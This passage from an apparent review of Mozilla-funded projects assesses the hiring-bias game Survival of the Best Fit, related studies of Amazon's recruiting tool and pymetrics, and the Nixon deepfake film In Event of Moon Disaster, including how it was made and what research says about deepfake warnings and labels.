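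This is awkward for teaching, because a sceptical student could conclude from the data that the software was largely right about blue people. If the game draws its CVs from the same distributions, a player who ignores colour and hires by score will also end up with mostly orange staff. MSU CMSE acknowledges that the makers designed the data to be biased at every step, and stresses that being blue or orange does not determine ability. One could also treat the lower scores as the result of unequal opportunity, which makes sense for schooling, but the code lowers skill and ambition by just as much.

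The game would have made its point more clearly if blue and orange applicants had the same scores. If blue applicants still needed a score of 23, about 22% of them would count as employable, compared with 66% of orange applicants. Discrimination would then account for the whole difference, and an applicant's city would still reveal their colour.

### Whether the player's choices matter

Some players objected that the company fails whatever they do. In June 2019 Paul van der Laken, who had written a dissertation on data analysis in personnel management, recommended the game in a blog post also titled *Survival of the Best Fit* (2019). A commenter named Joaquin called it "complete BS", writing that a player could hire only residents of "Blueville" and still be accused of teaching the software to discriminate against them. Van der Laken replayed the game, hired only blue applicants and got the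 same ending. Van der Laken called this "a bit of a disappointment" but still thought the game explained well how machine learning can go wrong.

One of the makers replied in the comments that the game did respond to players' choices but was "a bit hardcoded" to deliver the same message to people who hired mostly blue applicants. In those cases, the maker wrote, the bias came from the large company's historical data. The team had decided that getting the point across to new players mattered more than reacting to each hire, and it planned to make the source of the bias clearer.

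This reply is sound as an account of machine learning. In a few minutes a player can make perhaps a few dozen decisions, which would have little effect among the hundreds or thousands in a purchased data set. A real start-up with no bias in its own hiring could buy such data and get a biased model. But the engineers in the game promise software that will copy the player. A player who hired only blue applicants and then reads that the software is biased against blue applicants has good reason to feel cheated. The two explanations also call for different remedies. An employer can check its own records for prejudice, but it has to ask the supplier about bias in purchased data.

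A guide to educational games from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, wrongly says that the hiring system amplifies the player's own bias, "conscious or not". The game's ending is fixed, so it can't reflect the player's bias. Roca and Bolger make better use of this problem in MSU CMSE's *Day 24 Pre-Class*, where they ask students to play several times and note what stays the same regardless of their choices, before showing them the code in class.

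### Amazon and pymetrics

The best-known real case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and abandoned. According to Yue Li's Leiden University master's thesis, *Exploring algorithmic bias through games* (2025), Amazon trained the software on its own hiring history, in which men had been the majority for ten years, and the software marked down CVs containing the word "women". TechTalks gives "women's basketball" as an example. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters made the case public on 10 October 2018. Mozilla had stopped taking applications on 1 August, so the four makers had proposed their game before the story broke.

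Amazon's tool supports the game's central claim that software can learn discrimination from past hiring, but not the game's dramatic ending. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that Amazon "almost deployed" the tool. The tool is also weak evidence about hiring software today, because it was one company's project and CV-reading software has changed a great deal since.

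In June 2026, Bommasani and four colleagues presented much broader evidence from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with short games instead of their CVs. In one game, applicants pop balloons to measure their appetite for risk. Models trained on each employer's current staff then sort applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend". Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* reports that the researchers obtained more than 4 million applications, from about 3 million people, for nearly 2,000 positions between 2018 and 2022.

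The researchers tested for bias using the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law, which flags a position for possible discrimination if the software recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. (In the game's data, the blue group's rate is 7% of the orange group's.) They also required the difference to be statistically significant. The applications as a whole met the four-fifths standard, but when the team examined each position separately, it found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one job where the software appeared biased against their group. These percentages don't measure how many people lost a job through bias. If the rates had been equal, the software would have recommended 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates.

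Averages can hide bias because opposite errors cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, describes a model that recommends too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for jobs in finance. The overall rate looks balanced even though the group is losing the finance jobs. This helps explain why earlier audits looked reassuring. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that pymetrics claims to test its models against the four-fifths rule before using them and to retrain them where necessary. The test cannot guarantee the result for a particular job, because the people who apply may differ from those in the test.

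The models never receive an applicant's name or race. Bana suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, as the city does for colour in *Survival of the Best Fit*, and notes that someone in poverty may have a different attitude to risk from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana stresses that the study contains no causal evidence. It also doesn't establish whether human recruiters would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

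The study also covers a danger that a game about one company leaves out. If many employers use the same supplier, they may all reject the same person. Of the applicants who tried for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, and neither were 4% of those who tried for ten. Both rates were higher than the researchers would expect if employers decided independently. For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 83,000 applications went to 108 large US firms. There, assuming independent decisions predicted the rate of universal rejection very accurately.

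These results suggest that the game portrays proxies realistically but makes bias look too easy to discover. In the game, complaints from rejected applicants reveal the bias within minutes. Applicants to a real company seldom know how others fared, and in this case the disparity came out only because pymetrics shared its data with researchers.

### Use in classrooms

NYU Abu Dhabi says that educators worldwide use the game, but no player count has been found. Michigan State was still using it in autumn 2025, when MSU CMSE's *Day 25* paired it with an article about Amazon's tool. A schoolteacher on the forum of Code.org, which provides computing lessons for schools, recommended the game in *Update Article For Unit 5* after another online exercise about bias stopped working. The Dutch research institute Waag, in a piece also titled *Survival of the Best Fit*, suggests using the game to start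 a conversation about discrimination.

Some teachers have used the game to teach other subjects. The librarian Shelby Hallman built a workshop, *Rise Against the Machines*, around algorithmic bias in search engines. The University of Virginia's Teaching Hub recommends a lesson with almost the same learning outcomes in *Understanding Algorithmic Bias*, but with "generative AI outputs" in place of "search engine results". Because the game is about software that sorts job applicants into two groups, the teacher has to explain how far the comparison with a search engine or a chatbot holds.

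### What players learn

Nobody appears to have published a test of what people learn from *Survival of the Best Fit*. The closest study comes from Northeastern University in Boston, where students in a machine-learning course played the game in small groups during a two-session ethics module. They discussed whether any group had devised a hiring procedure with both fair treatment and fair outcomes, which is hard to do because the game's ending is fixed. For *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) surveyed students before and after modules in five courses, with funding from another Mozilla programme, and could match 189 pairs of answers.

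Students' agreement that technology design involves value judgements at many points rose from 3.87 to 4.21 on a five-point scale. They also became slightly less inclined to think that whatever the law permits is morally acceptable. But there was no control group, and answers to a check question also changed. That question was about how certain students had been of their choice of degree before they enrolled, which an ethics class could not have affected. Only one of the five courses is described as using the game, and the results do not separate its effect from that of the lectures and discussions.

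Li's thesis tested a different game, *Echoes of Algorithm*, in which the player is a journalist investigating discrimination in hiring. Forty-two university students answered questions before and after playing. Their understanding of historical and systemic bias improved significantly, and they became more alert to possible unfairness in algorithms. The study had no control group, so Li cannot show that the game taught them more than a short article would have, or rule out that the first questionnaire had prepared them for the second. Li also reports a greater willingness to challenge biased decisions, but asked about intentions only after the game, with no earlier answers for comparison. Li did not check what the students remembered or did later. Even a strong result would not necessarily apply to *Survival of the Best Fit*, which has a different story and a much-criticised ending.

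Studies of other games have similar limits. *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026) describes a workshop in which 16 girls aged 13 to 18 played two games about bias in AI-generated images. According to Tandemly's *Transformational Games*, the share who considered AI bias harmful rose from 44% to 81%, or six more girls, but the workshop also included lessons about AI and stereotypes. In *FairPlay* (2025), 20 volunteers tried a game in which players adjust an automated decision system until they agree that it is fair. Asked whether the game had improved their understanding of bias, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 5, barely above neutral.

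Such self-ratings are weak evidence in any case. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 personnel staff and 35 job seekers an interactive tool for checking job recommendations for bias. Most participants correctly identified the group that fared worst. But their ratings of their own understanding of the tool's fairness measures depended on their prior familiarity with the subject and did not match their test results. Their median test score was 39.6% before they used the tool to look for bias and 43.2% afterwards.

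## In Event of Moon Disaster: a deepfake of President Nixon

*In Event of Moon Disaster* is a six-minute film in which President Nixon goes on television to tell Americans that the Apollo 11 astronauts will die on the moon. Nixon never gave this speech, but the text is genuine. His speechwriter William Safire wrote it on 18 July 1969, two days before the landing, in case Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin could not return. Nixon was to say that fate had ordained that the men would "stay on the moon to rest in peace". Safire noted that the president should telephone the "widows-to-be" before the speech. Co-director Halsey Burgund points out in Elsner's podcast episode *Richard Nixon Hoped to Never Say These Words about Apollo 11* (2022) that Armstrong and Aldrin would still have been alive and could have heard the broadcast.

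Burgund is a sound artist. The other director, Francesca Panetta, led the *Guardian*'s virtual reality studio before joining the MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality, which produced the film. They worked out the idea with Magnus Bjerg and Jeff DelViscio, two journalists on fellowships at MIT. In an interview with Knight Science Journalism (2020), DelViscio recalled bringing up Safire's speech and credited Bjerg with the idea of deepfaking it.

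The work opened at IDFA in Amsterdam on 22 November 2019. MIT News' *MIT art installation aims to empower a more discerning public* describes visitors sitting on vintage furniture in a mock 1960s living room, surrounded by three screens. Mozilla had expected a free web version by May 2020. It launched on 20 July, the 51st anniversary of the moon landing, according to MIT Open Learning's *On July 20, MIT Virtuality launches "In Event of Moon Disaster"*.

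### How the makers changed Nixon's mouth and voice

The directors hired the Israeli company Canny AI for the video and the Ukrainian company Respeecher for the voice. They also hired Lewis D. Wheeler, a Boston actor. Canny's method, video dialogue replacement, keeps the original face and changes how the mouth moves, rather than pasting one person's face over another's as many deepfakes do. The company mainly uses this method to match speakers' lips to dubbed dialogue.

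The directors filmed Wheeler reading Safire's speech 20 times. They then searched hours of archive footage for two minutes in which Nixon's page turns, head movements and gestures would fit the reading. In *Why We Made This Deepfake*, Panetta and Burgund say they chose Nixon's 1974 resignation broadcast partly because he was visibly emotional. Canny's model had learned from many images how the parts of a face move together in speech. It transferred Wheeler's mouth movements to Nixon and rebuilt the footage frame by frame, altering the mouth, chin, neck and part of the suit. The blinks, the glances at the script and the distress in his face are Nixon's own, though he was distressed about losing the presidency.

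Panetta's *How rewriting history with a deepfake moon landing video could help spot misinformation* describes the source footage as a speech about Vietnam. The directors' longer account and the *Behind the Scenes* page on the project's website both identify it as Nixon's resignation speech.

Respeecher's software converts one person's speech into another person's voice. It must be trained on recordings of both people saying the same words with the same timing, so Wheeler spent days in a studio listening to snippets of Nixon and repeating them. Some "weren't even complete words", he told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review, as quoted by FlowingData (2020). Wheeler copied Nixon's rhythm and intonation but not his accent, because no actor could have kept up an impression consistently for three days. The model learned to turn Wheeler's voice into Nixon's from two to three hours of paired recordings.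 It then converted Wheeler's reading of the speech, keeping Wheeler's pauses and solemn delivery.

Building the voice model took three weeks, mainly because the Nixon recordings were 50 years old, and the first results were muffled. In *Stranding astronauts on the moon*, Panetta and Burgund also recall that the output became much worse when they used one good microphone for the training clips and a different one for the speech. The directors then spent weeks manually combining several versions of the synthetic voice, adding background sound and adjusting the length of each phrase to match the lips.

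The directors said the whole job took three months. Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech and an Information Ecosystem at Risk* says it took more than half a year, perhaps counting the planning or the documentation. The directors found the effort "comforting" because it meant good deepfakes were still hard to make, but they cited predictions that ordinary people would be able to make perfect ones within a year. That difficulty no longer offers much protection. Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement* describes current systems whose faces, voices and gestures often seem indistinguishable from real footage.

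### How ordinary editing caused the crash

Nixon speaks for only about two of the film's six minutes. It opens with real CBS coverage, presented by the newsreader Walter Cronkite, and then uses real mission footage to tell a false story. Panetta searched the mission's audio for any sound of stress, which was difficult because astronauts train to stay calm. She found one alarm and repeated it over and over. Communications seem to fail, and shots of the lunar surface lead viewers to conclude that the lander has crashed. Grossman, in *Dizzying deep fake video turns an iconic American moment into a horror story*, compares the sequence, with its quick cuts and worried voices, to a horror film.

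None of this required machine learning. Burgund calls it a "cheap fake" and says the techniques are more widely available than deepfakes. He also thinks the true material makes the false speech far more believable. The directors wanted to show a range of deceptions, from simple cuts to AI, but most press coverage focused on the synthetic Nixon.

That emphasis gives deepfakes more importance than the evidence supports. PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises experiments in which researchers randomly assigned 5,750 Americans to fabricated videos of public officials, authentic videos, or similar misinformation as text or audio. The fabricated videos deceived people, but no more than the text and audio did. In Science & Film's *Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund on Deepfakes*, the directors say a large video platform told them that it had much bigger problems with misinformation than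 deepfakes.

### The missing attention data

Mozilla's award announcement described a rather different project, a website that would present real coverage of the landing beside deepfakes and other false content. The makers would track viewers' attention to see which captivated them more. The finished film instead joins true and false material into a single story, with explanatory articles around it. No attention data have come to light, and the directors' accounts of the work don't mention any tracking, so they probably dropped the idea. This is a pity, because the tracking could have been a small test of whether false coverage holds people's attention better than the truth.

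The website had a quiz about which parts of the film were real. According to STARTS Prize's *In Event of Moon Disaster*, the film's entry in a European competition for art and technology, the quiz was meant to evaluate the awareness campaign. Panetta and Burgund have only outlined the results. Visitors seemed sure about just one of the four questions, whether the NASA footage was real, and split roughly in half on the others. More than half correctly identified Nixon's face as synthetic.

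The directors take this as a hint that synthetic media can deceive people or at least confuse them. If the only choices were "real" and "fake", guessing would produce an even split. These visitors had also just watched the film on a website about deepfakes. The directors don't say how many people took part. They also don't describe any answers from before the film or from people who had not seen it, so the quiz cannot show whether the film taught anyone anything.

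The question about NASA is also easier than it looks. The footage is real, so a visitor could correctly answer "real" without noticing that the makers had rearranged the shots and repeated the alarm.

### Whether the film spreads what it warns about

Bjerg says that several people who saw the Nixon sequence thought the president had really filmed the speech and the team had found it in an archive. Pakinam Amer, the project's senior writer, was also surprised by how many people believed it.

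MIT had chosen the moon landing partly because nearly everyone knows that it succeeded, which would make the deepfake "starkly obvious". That knowledge makes viewers unlikely to believe that Armstrong and Aldrin died, but it does little to prevent the mistake Bjerg describes, because few people know whether Nixon recorded a speech in case the landing failed.

Panetta and Burgund answer the charge of spreading misinformation with an "emphatic no". They argue that something presented as untrue, in an artistic and educational setting, is not misinformation. At IDFA they covered the surrounding walls with spoof period advertisements for deepfake technology and gave visitors a newspaper explaining how the team had made the film and how to spot a deepfake. The website offers similar material. Experts they consulted, including people at Mozilla, told them that the problem is the intent to deceive.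 Burgund was less categorical in the interview with Elsner, accepting that the project had to create misinformation "to a certain extent" and then identify it.

The directors' intent determines whether they were lying, but not how viewers will interpret a short clip. In autumn 2019, months before the website opened, a clip of the speech reached the front page of Reddit's video forum and drew more than 35,000 upvotes. The post may well have identified the speech as fake, but the clip circulated without the advertisements and newspapers that accompanied the speech in Amsterdam. In Digital Trends' *How artists and activists are using deepfakes as a force for good*, Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project warns that excerpts from well-meant works can cause harm when taken out of context.

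Stephanie Lepp's *Deep Reckonings*, from the same round of awards, puts the warning in the videos themselves. The plan called for watermarks, and ISEA Archives' *"Deep Reckonings" by Stephanie Lepp* describes the finished series as "explicitly-marked". MIT Docubase's *Deep Reckonings* dates it to 2020, so at least ten of Mozilla's fifteen winners reached the public. The original subject was the dangers of synthetic media, but Lepp's speakers mostly confront their own conduct. In the videos, Mark Zuckerberg faces the results of his techno-utopianism, and the broadcaster Alex Jones reckons with the conspiracy theories he has spread. Brett Kavanaugh, the US Supreme Court justice, says he may have committed sexual assault, which the real Kavanaugh denies.

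Lepp can use watermarks freely because her videos don't need to fool anyone. In early 2019 she tried out the idea with an actor voicing an imaginary confession by Pope Francis. Survivors of sexual abuse by clergy told her that it comforted them even though they knew it was fiction, according to Noorderlicht, a Dutch arts organisation. The Nixon film depends on viewers briefly believing it, and a label across the screen would weaken that belief. Someone could crop a watermark out of Lepp's videos, but people who only share a clip would normally share the warning too.

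### What warnings and labels achieve

MIT said it designed the installation to teach people to distinguish reality from deepfakes on their own. Panetta and Burgund had an easier standard for success, which was that a viewer would later remember how believable the film was and look more critically at videos on Facebook.

People who look at videos more critically do not necessarily judge them better. In two online survey experiments, researchers warned some voters about deepfakes before showing them videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve both manipulated and real videos, but no better at identifying the manipulated ones. A person could therefore pass the directors' test and still reject more genuine footage than before.

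The directors knew of this danger. Panetta told Science & Film about the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and called it much more dangerous than a deepfake. Bjerg feared that the mere existence of deepfakes would erode trust. The film offers more than a brief warning. It comes with explanations and teaching material that might produce better judgement, though nobody is known to have tested this.

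Spotting fakes is also harder in everyday life than in an experiment. People detect fewer fakes when they are distracted, when fakes are rare, when clips are short or when the picture is poor. In the installation, the poor picture of 1974 footage on an old television can hide small faults. However, a Popdust reviewer who watched the film online thought the fake Nixon wasn't "quite perfect".

Labels on individual videos have worked better than general warnings, at least for helping people remember what was real. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people real and deepfake videos of President Biden, each labeled as real or fake. Participants later classified 93.8% of the deepfakes correctly but only 84.2% of the real videos, so they were wrong more than twice as often about the real ones. Mistaking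 some real videos for fakes is a much smaller problem than general disbelief, but it is still a form of doubt about genuine footage.

Remembering that a video is fake doesn't cancel its influence, however. Red Sky Alliance describes a University of Bristol study in which researchers warned viewers that a video was a deepfake. Its content affected their judgement even when they said they believed the warning. PsyPost reports similar results from an experiment in two countries. Participants found deepfakes of politicians far less believable than authentic videos, but the deepfakes still damaged the politicians' reputations.

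These findings matter more for *Deep Reckonings* than for the Nixon film. Nixon died in 1994, and a dignified speech of mourning is unlikely to harm his reputation. Lepp's subjects are alive, and she wants the imaginary confessions to affect how people think about public figures who admit mistakes. After watching the video, a viewer might become more forgiving of Kavanaugh or more convinced of his guilt, and the label may not prevent either effect.

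### Audience, prizes and money

The makers, Panetta and Burgund, report more than 1 million views on their site and YouTube. The figure counts views, so it may include repeat visits and people who watched only the speech. It is still more reliable than anything available for Stealing Ur Feelings or Survival of the Best Fit.

Festivals in Copenhagen, Bristol and New York selected the installation after its Amsterdam opening. It later became the centrepiece of *Deepfake: Unstable Evidence on Screen*, an exhibition at New York's Museum of the Moving Image from December 2021 to May 2022. Visitors saw earlier examples of media manipulation before they reached the living room, and explanations of the film afterwards. Panetta thought this let people engage more deeply than they could online.

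The film is also used in teaching. Joshua Glick, the project's education producer, developed a curriculum around it, and MIT uses it in a free online course, *Media Literacy in the Age of Deepfakes*. *Perils and possibilities of synthetic media-as-mass media*, the MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality's course page on the film, presents it as an example of both the persuasive power of deepfakes and ways to combat misinformation. Neither MIT's announcements nor the directors' accounts include the number of students who have used the material.

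Much of the press was enthusiastic. A radio report carried by KUER (2020), a public station in Utah, called the video "an incredibly convincing fake", and Fortune (2020) covered the web release. But some of the most detailed coverage came from people connected with the project. DelViscio, who had helped conceive and edit the film, wrote about it for Scientific American, where he was a senior editor. The magazine also produced a 30-minute documentary around the film. Amer wrote about it in *The Boston Globe*. In Event of Moon Disaster's *About the Project* also lists Hao, who reported on Wheeler's work for MIT Technology Review, among the project's writers.

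The Emmys' *Outstanding Interactive Media* confirms the Emmy that Mozilla credits to its awardees, listing *In Event of Moon Disaster* as the 2021 winner for interactive documentary over four other nominees. IDFA had given the film a special jury award for creative technology in 2019. The Webby Awards' page for the film records only a nomination in 2021, while *Deep Reckonings* won two Webbys that year. Mozilla has cited the Emmy alongside its claim that the film "deepened the public's understanding of deepfakes", but gives no measurement of that understanding.

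Mozilla never published the film's share of the 2019 awards, and no total budget is known. The other supporters were IDFA, two MIT centres, Canny AI and Respeecher. MIT's contribution must have been considerable, since Panetta worked on the film as part of her job there. Canny AI and Respeecher had a commercial interest in a convincing result. Respeecher's *AI Voice Cloning Brings Nixon's Unheard Moon Disaster Speech to Life* now promotes the synthetic voice as "indistinguishable from the original".
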